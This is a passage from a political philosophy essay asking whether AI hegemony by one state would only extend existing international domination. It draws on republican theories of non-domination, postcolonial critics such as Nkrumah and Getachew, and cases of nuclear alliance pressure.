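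This combined position assumes that domination comes in degrees, or at least that a state can be dominated in some matters and not in others. A theorist who holds it can no longer say that Japan is free or that its position is like a slave's. She must also give the same verdict on unchecked power wherever she finds it, including inside NATO. That protects her from the charge of inconsistency, but she then has to explain why she does not want every ally to leave at once. The natural explanation is that leaving might expose some of them to a worse master, though this does not make their present dependence just.

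### A standard that nearly every state fails

The defender may object that if Japan and most other countries fail this standard, knowing that AI hegemony would also fail it does not help anyone decide anything.

Pettit acknowledges that his ideals "far outrun anything that has been achieved in national politics anywhere" (quoted in *"Globalising Sovereignty"?*, 2015). He allows that people may have to settle for an approximation for now, but he says this about how far a people controls its own government. He sets no threshold for relations between states, and his remark includes no figure or test that someone could apply to those relations.

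A republican who set an interim threshold for those relations low enough for the present order to pass would be granting that the order is tolerable for now, which is most of what step 2 needs. If she set it so high that nearly everyone failed, the objection would return. Gädeke raises a different problem. She thinks nobody may suspend a people's claim against domination on pragmatic grounds. A strong state that decided by itself that its allies had enough freedom for now would be exercising the power they complain of.

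The standard is more useful for comparing arrangements than for passing or failing them. Suppose the United States could share advanced AI either by licensing it country by country and keeping the right to cancel, or through a body in which the recipients vote and can challenge a cancellation before independent judges. Neither would make the recipients its equals, but Pettit's view that states should give aid multilaterally clearly favours the shared body. Most of his practical advice is of this kind: weaker states should combine, richer ones should help failing states recover without leaving them dependent, and outsiders should intervene only on widely recognised grounds. A government could follow this advice without believing that free and equal peoples will ever exist.

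The ideal of non-domination is much less helpful when every available option involves a master. If one possible hegemon is kind and another cruel, but both have the same unchecked power, they dominate equally. Republicans can still prefer the kind one, since they agree that a slave is better off if his master does not beat him. But that preference comes from caring about how people fare. Aschenbrenner thinks the choice between an American and a Chinese lead is of this sort.

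## Critics who deny that the present order is tolerable

The leaders of countries that became independent after 1945 were familiar with having to choose between masters. Many of them thought independence had left their people under a less visible kind of foreign power. They would have rejected the argument that AI hegemony would only extend the domination states already accept, because in their view their countries had never accepted it.

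### Independence on paper

Kwame Nkrumah led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957 and governed it until a coup in 1966. In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism*, Nkrumah (1965) described states that have "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders direct their economies and, through them, their policy. Foreign troops may garrison such a state, but he thought control usually works through money. A foreign power might pay part of the government's running costs, place civil servants where they can dictate policy, or impose a banking system that controls the country's foreign exchange.

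Nkrumah thought neo-colonialism was worse than old-fashioned colonial rule. A colonial power at least had to justify its actions at home and protect the local people who served it, but a neo-colonial power had to do neither, which he called "power without responsibility". His view is hard to reconcile with Lake's scale, on which a country becomes less subordinate as it moves from empire towards full sovereignty. If Nkrumah is right, a country can become formally independent while the foreign power that dominates it is freed from one of the few checks on its actions.

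He accepted foreign capital but cared about who decided how it was used. Ghana welcomed investment that fitted its national plan, and he conceded that an investor might earn more there than in a neo-colonial state. He also argued that neo-colonial rulers owe their office to foreign backers, so they have little interest in schools or in helping workers bargain with foreign firms.

Nkrumah's signs of foreign control are too broad to prove domination by themselves. Many governments take foreign money and still ignore foreign advice, so a critic has to show that the outsider could punish a refusal. Nkrumah also predicted that neo-colonialism would inevitably collapse and bring down the social system of the countries that relied on it. This has not happened in the sixty years since.

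### A world without masters

The political theorist Adom Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after Empire*, studies Nkrumah and other English-speaking Black leaders and thinkers, including Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica. Getachew argues that they wanted an international order free of domination, because a new state could not govern itself securely while stronger powers could interfere. The usual account is that they wanted nation-states like Europe's and got them. Like Pettit, Getachew's subjects started from the position of the slave, though they had the Atlantic slave trade in mind rather than ancient Rome.

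They had seen that independence without such an order did not protect states from domination. In an interview with Black Agenda Report, Getachew points to three Black states that were already independent between the world wars. Haiti was under occupation for nineteen years. Liberia came under financial domination that nearly led to supervised foreign rule under a League of Nations mandate. Ethiopia joined the League on unequal terms, and Italy invaded it anyway.

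In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Adom Getachew argues that League membership helped others dominate Ethiopia and Liberia, because it gave them heavy obligations and few rights. This is a problem for Ikenberry, whose best evidence is what the United States offered fellow democracies after 1945. Nobody made Ethiopia a comparable offer when it joined the League in 1923.

The leaders Getachew studies tried several remedies. They turned self-determination into a right at the United Nations. Nkrumah also wanted an African federation large enough to resist outsiders. The Nation's *Decolonization and the Pursuit of an Egalitarian International Order* recounts that he took the murder of Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first prime minister, as a reminder that African states had to repel such threats together. But his critics rejected a strong central government, and the project gave way to looser cooperation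 between separate states.

### The New International Economic Order

The most ambitious remedy came in May 1974, when governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974). Developing countries had a majority in the Assembly by then, and the oil exporters had just shown that producers of raw materials could force rich countries to pay more. Franczak, in *Our Planet*, treats the oil crisis as the event that moved the plan "from idea to practice". In the declaration, the governments complained that developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people but 30 per cent of its income, under a system that dated from a time when most of them were not yet independent.

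They wanted every state to be free to nationalise its resources without coercion and to regulate multinational companies on its territory. They also asked for better prices for their raw materials relative to the manufactured goods they imported, trade preferences they would not have to reciprocate, and access to modern technology. Above all, they wanted a full and equal part in decisions about the world economy.

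Nyerere described the poor states as an international "trade union of the poor". As Boston Review (2018) explains, supporters of the New International Economic Order modelled it on the welfare state. Rich countries' governments helped their own farmers when crop prices collapsed, so supporters argued that the United Nations should do the same for countries that depended on coffee or bauxite. They wanted a share of the wealth and an equal vote on the terms. This went well beyond the share in AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer outsiders on the leader's terms.

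The developing countries won lower tariffs on some goods and little else. Their bargaining power soon shrank, because expensive oil hurt the many poor countries that had to import it, and falling prices for their exports pushed them into debt. Washington preferred to negotiate issue by issue, and according to *The New International Economic Order stumbled once before*, this overstretched the developing countries and strained their unity. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund opposed the plan too.

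Jamaica had the same difficulties at home. Manley took office in 1972 with a programme of land redistribution and stronger labour rights, but the country depended on a few exports and ran short of foreign currency. It began a structural adjustment programme in 1977, and Manley accepted IMF terms that required a 30 per cent devaluation, deep cuts in public spending and the sale of state assets. Gilman, in *The NIEO as Usable Past*, describes how lenders then spread such programmes across the developing world, on the theory that poor countries' own policies had kept them poor. He calls the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were necessary.

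Some of the supporters' economic claims were too pessimistic. In a speech quoted in *Legal Aspects of the New International Economic Order*, Nyerere said that within the existing structures poor nations "must remain poor" whatever they did. Yet South Korea was poor when Nkrumah wrote his book, and it is now one of the world's largest makers of computer chips. Defenders of the present order can fairly cite such cases, but they are a better reply to the complaint about poverty than to Nkrumah's complaint about power, since Japan was even richer and still faced American pressure when it negotiated with Trump over tariffs.

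### Hierarchy in the rules

Scholars in a school called Third World Approaches to International Law think the rules themselves are part of the problem, though a defender might say that these are complaints about strong states breaking or bending good rules. The best-known statement of the school's view is Antony Anghie's *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005). Anghie argues that colonial conquest shaped the idea of sovereign equality from the beginning, whereas in the textbook story Europeans worked it out among themselves and later extended it to everyone else. Nineteenth-century European lawyers denied that African rulers were sovereigns with a claim to the law's protection, but treated them as sovereign enough to sign away their land.

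Stricter enforcement would not have helped those rulers much. Lovett thinks even self-serving rules reduce domination, but Anghie's history shows how little such rules may help the people they disadvantage.

Critics often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. India refused to sign it. In 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called this division "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why nuclear deterrence should make the great powers secure but be dangerous in Indian hands. He wanted the world either to disarm completely or to accept that every country had the same right to security.

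Singh's word "apartheid" is unfair in one respect, because India refused to take part in the nuclear regime, a choice black South Africans did not have under apartheid. But his complaint would apply with little change to Aschenbrenner's plan for AI, which is modeled on that regime. Someone who thinks the nuclear bargain was unjust will see the precedent as a reason to reject the plan.

### The argument turned round

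All these critics can accept step 1 of the argument from the existing order and use it to reach the opposite conclusion:

1. Most states already live under the unchecked power of other states.
2. That condition is unjust, and many of those states have said so.
3. AI hegemony would extend it and make it harder to end.
4. So AI hegemony would make an existing injustice worse.

This reversed argument works even if AI hegemony differs from the present only in degree. A farmer struggling to repay a moneylender will not be reassured to hear that the next loan has the same terms. The charge of inconsistency does not apply to these critics, since they object to the dollar's role as well as to AI hegemony. They still have to compare AI hegemony with what would happen without it, so they need some evidence that AI would make the present order worse or more lasting.

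They also reasonably ask, about step 2, who is supposed to have tolerated the order. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the postwar system with stability and very fast growth in the more advanced countries, but notes that it largely ignored developing countries' concerns about trade. The defender seems to be relying on two different groups of countries. Step 1 is a claim about "most states", which have to include places like Jamaica and Ghana, while most of the evidence that the condition is tolerable comes from places like Japan and Canada.

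The voting record gives little support to the claim that states accept the present order. In December 1974 the General Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States to go with its declaration, and only six states voted against it, including the United States, Britain and West Germany. Governments risk little by voting in the General Assembly, however, and many of the same governments went on borrowing from the IMF, which Lake might count as tacit acceptance. But Manley borrowed because Jamaica was running out of foreign currency, so his borrowing is evidence of how few alternatives he had and very weak evidence of his opinion of the IMF.

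These critics also do not share the sense that something precious was lost in 2025, when the United States turned on its allies. *Navigating the Perfect Storm* (2026), by DAWN, a feminist network of the Global South, argues that the turbulence of the Trump era is not "an aberration" and has exposed lasting asymmetries in how the world is governed. So a return to Washington's earlier manners would not be enough to make these critics accept AI hegemony.

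### AI as a new dependence

Writers from Africa, Asia and Latin America have started to apply this criticism to AI. Most discuss dependence on American and Chinese suppliers rather than on a single hegemon, but some of what they describe would support the claim that AI makes the present order harder to end.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that poor countries have long competed by offering cheap labour. Companies that moved telemarketing and computer services abroad could automate the work and bring it home, and better robots could let manufacturers do the same. The poor countries would lose income, and with it some of the little bargaining power they have. This is a forecast, but earlier resistance relied on rich countries needing the labour of poor ones, and a trade union of the poor would have much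 less to threaten if that need disappeared.

Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, a 2026 article by the consultant Guilherme Schneider, describes a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. He imagines a Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software on credit from a Chinese or Western consortium. When citizens ask how often the system misidentifies people, officials say the code is a trade secret. If the government challenges the supplier, it risks losing its financing and future updates. Nkrumah worried about foreign civil servants in positions to dictate policy, and in Schneider's scenario the software plays part of that role.

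He also imagines foreign cloud companies running a country's power grid or ports, so that a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt the service. He calls the general danger "technological vassalage". These scenarios are hypothetical, and the customer in them can at least choose between two sets of suppliers.

### Invitations, rival patrons and other masters

A defender can answer that many of these states invite in the foreign powers they complain about. In January 2013 Mali's government asked France to stop an advance by jihadist fighters, and crowds cheered the French president when he visited. By August 2022 a military government had fallen out with France, the last French soldiers had left, and Russian mercenaries were fighting on the government's side.

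The invitation shows that Malians preferred French soldiers to the jihadists, but not that they accepted lasting dependence on France. France's departure is a bigger problem for the critics, because a neo-colonial power that leaves when its client falls out with it has little control over that client. Nkrumah partly conceded this when he wrote that a neo-colonial state may be unable to survive without a master and yet have "the ability to change masters", since great powers compete for clients.

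Some states do much better than exchange one dominant power for another. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which deal with both the United States and China on AI and try not to commit fully to either. South Korea sent more than half its chip exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul obtained waivers for the Korean factories there. Tran admits that this position is fragile, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers. The strategy also requires assets that most countries lack, such as Samsung's factories or Singapore's undersea cables.

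If states can play one patron against another, the power over them is partly checked. This weakens step 1, but it supports step 2 by making the present order easier to bear. The defender cannot use the same support for AI hegemony, because by definition no rival could match the hegemon, and a government that fell out with it would have no equally strong patron to turn to. A defender who argues that rivalry makes dependence tolerable today therefore has to explain what would replace that rivalry.

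The other reply is that the critics' preferred alternatives leave power unchecked too. Nkrumah welcomed the socialist countries as a check on the West, nine years after Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising. He had made Ghana a one-party state in 1964, and Getachew acknowledges that postcolonial states fell short of their democratic hopes. A right to nationalise without outside pressure protects a government that robs its people as well as one that serves them. Singh's remedy for nuclear inequality gave India a power over Nepal and Bangladesh that they could not match, and Pakistan tested its own weapons the same month as India.

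None of this makes American power just, but it does mean that critics who want to stop one country from dominating others with AI should prefer remedies that do not create another dominant power. Schneider suggests that Brazil could train open models on Portuguese and regional data and run them on public computers under strong oversight. That would make Brazil less dependent on foreign suppliers without giving it power over its neighbours, but it would offer little protection if the leading state's AI became far better than anything Brazil could run.

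## Whether domination comes in degrees

Step 3 of the argument from the existing order, that AI hegemony would differ from the present only in degree, can be true only if domination comes in degrees. The difference must also be modest to help the defender, since otherwise people who tolerate the present order have no reason to tolerate AI hegemony. The defender therefore needs an account of what makes one case of domination greater than another, and by how much. For example, how much Brazil would lose if the leading state's AI became far better than Brazil's depends on how domination grows as the gap between two states widens.

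Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, states the usual view that domination is "not an all-or-nothing affair". An all-or-nothing view might seem to help a defender of the argument, because a country under America's unchecked power today would already be as dominated as it could be, and AI hegemony could not make that worse. But Japan would then be as dominated as a slave, and hardly anyone would call that tolerable.

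### What makes domination greater

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit distinguishes the intensity of domination from its extent. Intensity depends mainly on how easily one party can interfere with the other, but also on how harshly it can do so and how little restrains it. Extent depends on how many of the other's choices it can interfere with. An American president who can raise a tariff by signing an order dominates Japan more intensely than one who must first persuade Congress. If the first president could also decide which payments Japanese banks may make, his domination would be more extensive.

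Lazar adds that some choices matter more than others. A boss who decides whether a worker gets gloves when she handles dangerous chemicals dominates her more than a boss who can only forbid colourful jewellery. These points don't settle whether a state that could do one terrible thing dominates people more than a state that could do a hundred irritating things.

Frank Lovett's theory is easier to score. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, summarises the version Lovett published in 2010. One party dominates another if they have a social relationship and three things are true of it:

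- **Dependence.** The weaker party would pay an unreasonably high cost to leave.
- **Imbalance of power.** The stronger party has enough extra power to interfere in the weaker party's choices.
- **Arbitrariness.** Nothing effective checks how the stronger party uses that power.

If domination comes in degrees, how far the United States dominates Japan would depend on what Japan would lose by breaking with Washington, what Washington can do to Japan compared with what Japan can do back, and how much rules limit Washington's choices.

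Pettit would consider the power of a hegemon that kept to its own self-serving rules more arbitrary than Lovett would, because they disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett defends a procedural test in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012).

The three factors may also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Pamela Pansardi's suggestion that exit cost and power are not fully separate, because one party's power over another may come from controlling something the other cannot get elsewhere. If Japan could not replace American AI models, that would raise both its exit cost and America's power over it.

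Lovett no longer thinks domination requires unequal power. Andreas Schmidt persuaded him with the example of two equally good gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other at will. Schmidt says they dominate each other. Two nuclear-armed rivals might be in a similar position, though fear of retaliation partly restrains each of them.

Whichever factors determine domination, Lovett needs it to be a quantity. BIEN's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2012), the Basic Income Earth Network's notice of his book, quotes his principle that a just society is one organised to "minimize the expected sum total domination" of its members, counting each equally. Applying this principle requires some idea of how much domination each member can expect to suffer.

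### An example with invented scores

Suppose a small state scores 4 out of 10 on each of Lovett's three factors. It would lose a fair amount by leaving its relationship with a strong state, it is a good deal weaker than that state, and the strong state mostly keeps its treaties but sometimes breaks them. Some years later the small state scores 9 on all three. Leaving would now ruin it, it can do almost nothing in return, and no treaty restrains the strong state for long. These scores and the thresholds in the table are invented.

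| How to combine the scores | Moderate (4, 4, 4) | Extreme (9, 9, 9) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 12 | 27 | 2.25 times as much |
| Multiply them | 64 | 729 | about 11 times as much |
| Call the state unfree from a total of 20 | free | unfree | loses its free status |
| Call the state unfree from a total of 10 | unfree | unfree | none |

Depending on the measure, the same change is slightly more than a doubling, an elevenfold increase, a loss of freedom, or no change of status. All four results are compatible with the claim that the two situations differ only in degree. But a difference in degree can matter a great deal. Debts of one week's wages and forty years' wages also differ only in degree, yet a bank has good reason to treat them differently.

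Multiplying the scores for dependence, imbalance of power and arbitrariness fits Lovett's 2010 theory better than adding them. A state might score 9 for dependence and 9 for imbalance, but zero for arbitrariness because of a very effective treaty. Adding gives 18, which would make this state more dominated than one with moderate scores on all three. But Lovett thinks there is no domination without arbitrary power, so the result should be zero, which is what multiplying gives.

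Multiplying the factors also makes each one matter more when the others are high. If only dependence rises from 4 to 9, the product rises from 64 to 144 for a state that scores 4 on the other two factors, and from 324 to 729 for a state that scores 9 on them. So although Japan has lived comfortably with high dependence, that is little evidence of how it would live with the same dependence and much weaker protection.

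If Pansardi is right, though, multiplying all three counts the same thing twice. Treating dependence and power as one factor gives 16 and then 81, about five times as much. Nobody has shown that a step from 4 to 5 in dependence equals the same step in arbitrariness, so none of these ratios should be taken as an estimate. The example shows only that a defender who calls the difference one of degree has not yet said how large it is.

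### The loss of free status

A government might care less about the total amount of domination than about whether its people still count as free. Pettit's latest statement of this idea is in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper he presented at New York University in September 2026. He says that republicans take "any degree of domination" to reduce a person's freedom somewhat. But he distinguishes the domination of a choice, which may always be somewhat bad, from the domination of a person, which is clearly objectionable.

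A free person needs enough security in her basic liberties to pass the eyeball test, but she doesn't need protection against trivial penalties. Some of her protection can come from outside the law, since a rich neighbour may leave her alone for fear of being ostracised. Her security can therefore rise or fall by small amounts, but she either has the status of a free person or lacks it. Pettit's straight-talk test would set the same kind of threshold for peoples.

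Cécile Laborde thinks domination is always an evil but becomes a tragedy when it lets someone deny people basic capabilities such as subsistence, so she would deal with those cases first. By that standard, it is far more urgent to address a foreign state's power to cut off a country's food imports than its power to raise that country's tariffs.

Lazar warns that a threshold can hide domination that builds up from small powers. He takes an example from Tom O'Shea about a psychiatric patient whose nurses decide when she may use the phone and whom she may spend time with. Suppose a committee checks the nurses' powers one at a time, asking whether the patient could still look a nurse in the eye. She could if the nurse chose only her dinner time, or only her bedtime. The committee therefore approves each power and misses that together they let the nurses run her life.

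The same mistake is easy to make with states. Japan already relies on American soldiers, currency and software, so a defender of the argument can compare each new power that AI might bring with an old one that seemed bearable. This comparison overlooks that the Japanese would be subject to all of these powers at once.

How long domination lasts also matters. Lazar describes a worker whose boss can give her the most repetitive job on the production line each week. One week of it is harmless, but a career of it would injure her. A country might likewise keep its self-respect through a few years of humouring a stronger one, but lose it if two generations of politicians learned that this was how to succeed.

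### From "no sharp line" to "no difference"

Since the underlying quantities are continuous, nobody can say exactly where a people stops being free, but the difference between the two ends of the scale is still important. A worker who can leave her boss for an equally good job is no less free in any way that matters if leaving costs her one pound more. But if the cost keeps rising by a pound at a time until leaving would take everything she has, and the laws that protect her are weakened by equally small steps, she ends up more or less a slave, though no single step made her one.

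The defender can't easily do without thresholds either, because in step 2 she calls the present condition tolerable, and "tolerable" implies a threshold as much as "free" does. If the lack of a sharp line erased the difference between free and unfree peoples, it would also erase the difference between tolerable and intolerable conditions, and she could not say that today's order is tolerable.

A better version of her inference is that a state a long way from the line will probably still be on the same side after a small change. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerated one tablet can sensibly guess that he will tolerate one and a quarter, but only if she knows roughly where the danger starts and how much she is adding. The defender likewise has to show roughly where the line is and how much domination AI hegemony would add, and calling the change "only a difference of degree" doesn't establish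 either.

Her opponent also has to show that AI hegemony would cross a threshold, not just that one exists. Republicans have not located the threshold very precisely even for persons. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say for certain. If Japan already fails the straight-talk test, as its tariff talks suggest, the opponent must also say what further status it would lose under AI hegemony. The most plausible answer is probably one like Laborde's, with several thresholds at different levels. A people may already be unable to speak plainly to Washington about trade, but still be able to feed itself, defend itself and choose its own government without permission.

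### Simpson's three masters

Some critics think Pettit's theory implies that everyone is unfree whatever happens, which would make measuring domination rather pointless. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, bases an argument about government on Keith Dowding's point that some coalition could always stop you. Pettit thinks citizens are free only if together they have the power to resist their state. But Simpson says that people who can together resist a state can together attack any one citizen.

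Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of them strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two of them could. One wants to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. Simpson thinks this slave is plainly dominated, because he would be in trouble if either of the kind masters changed her mind. Now suppose all three are kind. It still makes sense for the slave to ingratiate himself with them, and only their goodwill holds them back, so he is dominated in this case too.

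Simpson sets the example in rural India, where within living memory villagers in some areas lynched Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for using a shared well. Simpson supposes that everyone in one village has sincerely come to reject caste, and a Dalit pumps water without a thought of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit doesn't accept a powerful person's convictions as a check on her power. It seems to follow that the Dalit is still unfree, and so is everyone else who lives among other people, "kings, presidents and generals too". Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on the virtue of one's fellow citizens.

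If he is right about people, something similar should hold for states. Other countries could combine against any state today, including the United States, so every country would depend to some extent on the goodwill of others. Dependence on a hegemon's goodwill would then not be a decisive objection to the hegemon. This helps the defender somewhat, but Simpson's example also suggests a way to tell better positions from worse ones. With three kind masters, two have to turn against the slave before he is in danger, while with one master a single change of mind is enough. A country is safer if several governments would have to agree to ruin it than if one government could do so alone, even if it is not perfectly free in either case.

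Another response is to take into account how likely interference is. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, argues that if people are unfree whenever a constraint is possible, however improbable, unfreedom will be everywhere. The political theorist Ian Shapiro makes a related point with the example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much.

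On this approach, a kind hegemon would dominate less than a cruel one, which is the conclusion the defender wants. But she would need an estimate that covered every government the hegemon might have while its lead lasted. People who felt sure in 2015 that the United States would never threaten its allies with punishing tariffs would have been proved wrong within ten years.

### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

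In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny raises the objection that domination is everywhere, and also argues that republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with masters. Pettit's 2026 paper replies to him.

On the first charge, Pettit distinguishes the possibility *for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it chooses from the possibility *that* such an agent will come into existence or acquire the means to interfere. Only the first is domination. The second is a risk, to worry about in proportion to its probability. If somebody already has power over you, you have that worry, but you are also under their power however unlikely they are to use it.

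Switzerland's neighbours, for example, could choke off its trade by closing their borders together. If they had no habit of acting jointly, Pettit could say that they might come to dominate Switzerland but do not dominate it now. But all of them except Liechtenstein belong to the European Union, which has institutions for deciding trade policy together, so the power is much closer to being held by one agent.

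The distinction between possible and actual power is less clear for states than for persons. Japan has the plutonium and engineers to make nuclear weapons but has chosen not to. On Pettit's account, it does not dominate its neighbours with weapons it has not built. This may not reassure them much, because a rich government can turn a possible power into an actual one within a few years. Pettit also says that an agent must know it has a power in order to dominate. Kolodny replies that such powers tend to come to light. Pettit accepts this but says it makes domination likely, not yet actual.

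Pettit answers Simpson's argument, which Kolodny has taken up, with a further distinction between two kinds of group. A local council can make a new plan for almost any situation, while the lifeguards it hires have ready-made plans for only a few, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit says the people who control a democratic state are like the lifeguards. They can restrain the government through elections, courts and protests, but they have no shared plan for persecuting a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this does not give them a joint power to attack cyclists.

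This matters for Pettit's advice that weaker states should combine against stronger ones, since a coalition might only replace one master with another. If some weaker states signed a pact that committed them only to joint sanctions when a hegemon attacked one of them, then on Pettit's reasoning they could restrain the hegemon without gaining power over one another. Real coalitions are often more like the council. In July 2015 the eurozone governments agreed on new terms for lending to Greece, and the Greek government accepted them about a week after its voters had rejected an earlier offer.

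Kolodny also objects that the real complaint is about subordination, or ranking as somebody's inferior. People can be subordinated because another person has power over them, but also because they have less power than others over third parties, or because they get less respect for no good reason. Kolodny thinks subordination is bad only, or mainly, when it is "untempered". Inequalities of power matter less if they are brief, limited to a few matters, easy to escape or subject to rules that treat people as equals.

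Pettit replies that words like "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that slaves complain chiefly of their vulnerability to it. He also quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons at once, which explains how both sides can start from the same examples. His main criticism is that if subordination were the problem, the stronger person's goodwill could solve it. Subordination on Kolodny's account requires that the stronger person uses or welcomes her power, or that the weaker one submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says Torvald could end her subordination, without any change in the law, by being entirely well disposed to her and regretting his power.

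A theory like this would suit the defender of a kind hegemon, since a very modest American president who regretted his country's supremacy might not subordinate anyone. It would also make Ryosei Akazawa's conduct at the White House matter much more. His thanks to the president would count as submission, and he could have helped prevent the subordination by being less grateful. Pettit thinks this is a defect in the theory, because it leaves the weak to blame themselves.

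Kolodny thinks only individual people can be subordinated, and only to other individuals, so Japan as a state could not complain of being subordinated to the United States. But he also says that a state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. A Japanese citizen could therefore object to standing below American officials. Kolodny's reasons why citizens need not feel inferior to their own officials would mostly not apply to her, because she has no vote in American elections and the president does not answer to her.

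So even if the defender adopts Kolodny's theory, its tempering factors raise questions of degree again. A foreign president's power to set tariffs on Japanese goods is limited to trade and leaves Japan some room to find other customers. If a hegemon policed a worldwide ban on rival AI, its officials would be using their power and not just holding it, and no country could escape that power by trading with someone else.

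## Allies under another state's nuclear protection

Around thirty countries rely on the United States to risk nuclear war on their behalf, and that protection would be much harder to replace than a foreign market. These countries are the most persuasive example for the argument from the existing order, because many of them asked for American protection and would be alarmed to lose it. But their survival might also depend on the decision of a single foreigner, the American president.

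### How the umbrella works

A "nuclear umbrella", or extended deterrence, is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It works if an enemy considering an attack on Seoul fears American retaliation as much as it would if it attacked Chicago. This is hard to make believable, because the Americans might lose Chicago if they retaliated for Seoul. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris.

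The written promises to these allies are loosely worded. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each takes "such action as it deems necessary". The article does not mention nuclear weapons. American treaties with Japan and South Korea also leave each party to respond through its own constitutional processes.

Only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The United States keeps some bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to drop, and using them would require permission from both the allied government and Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. An ally such as Germany can advise the president, plan with him and refuse to drop a bomb, but it cannot order a strike or make him order one.

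In return, the ally usually provides bases, supports its protector on the issues the protector cares about most, and does not build its own nuclear weapons. South Korea goes further, since an American general would command its troops in a war. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, has promised to take back this wartime command before his term ends in 2030. In a Gallup Korea poll from August 2026, reported in The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), 46 per cent of South Koreans wanted the transfer by then, while 41 per cent wanted to postpone it and leave an American in command for now.

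The protector can threaten to end the alliance, but smaller threats are easier to carry out. It can withdraw some troops, or hint that its protection depends on an unrelated concession. American law restrains the president a little. Since 2023 it has barred him from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress has also set a minimum of 76,000 American troops in Europe. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, an American think tank, doubts that the minimum would survive a legal challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress*. Neither law obliges a president to fight for an ally.

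### How South Korea and Taiwan gave up the bomb

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, although the president, Park Chung-hee, objected. Park feared that the remaining troops would leave too, so he started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made American officials more suspicious of such purchases. They pressed Paris and Seoul to cancel the sale, and warned Seoul that it could lose American financing for a power reactor. South Korea gave up the French plant early in 1976. That year the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if the weapons work went on. Park had wanted a bomb because American protection might end, but he suspended the programme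 by the end of the year, largely because the Americans threatened to withdraw that protection. Some related research continued for a few years.

Taiwan's case is more unusual, because by the 1980s it had no formal American promise of defence to lose. Its defence treaty with the United States lapsed at the start of 1980, after Washington recognised the government in Beijing. Taiwan still bought American weapons and reactor fuel. Washington had already made it stop work on plutonium in the late 1970s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence that the work had resumed. Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor and abandoned its nuclear weapons programme within months, under American pressure.

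Both cases are clearly interference, since Washington used an ally's dependence to take away an option the ally wanted. They are less clearly arbitrary, because both governments had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American officials could say they were holding them to their word. But Washington did not apply this rule to everyone. Declassified records suggest that Richard Nixon stopped pressing Israel about its nuclear programme in 1969. South Korea and Taiwan could not have insisted on the same treatment.

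A defender can fairly add that the results were good, since both countries became rich democracies and East Asia probably has fewer nuclear weapons than it otherwise would. This supports the benefit version of the argument, but the South Koreans did not get to decide whether the benefit was worth the loss.

### Tariffs, troops and Greenland

South Korea and Taiwan came under pressure over weapons, a subject closely connected with their protection. More recent disputes have been about other things.

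In July 2025 the European Union accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. It also shelved the retaliatory tariffs it had prepared. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal as being about security and Ukraine as well as trade. His remark suggests that American protection influenced the decision, but does not prove that it was decisive. Donald Trump had threatened a tariff of 30 per cent, so European exporters would have had reason to settle even without American troops in Europe.

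The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, is a much clearer case. In January 2026 Trump refused to rule out taking the island by force and announced punitive tariffs against European countries that opposed its sale, then dropped both threats, as TAG24's *Trump says decision on pulling more US troops out of Europe depends* recounts. When he announced a vague deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Denmark replied that NATO could not negotiate on its behalf and that sovereignty was a "clear red line".

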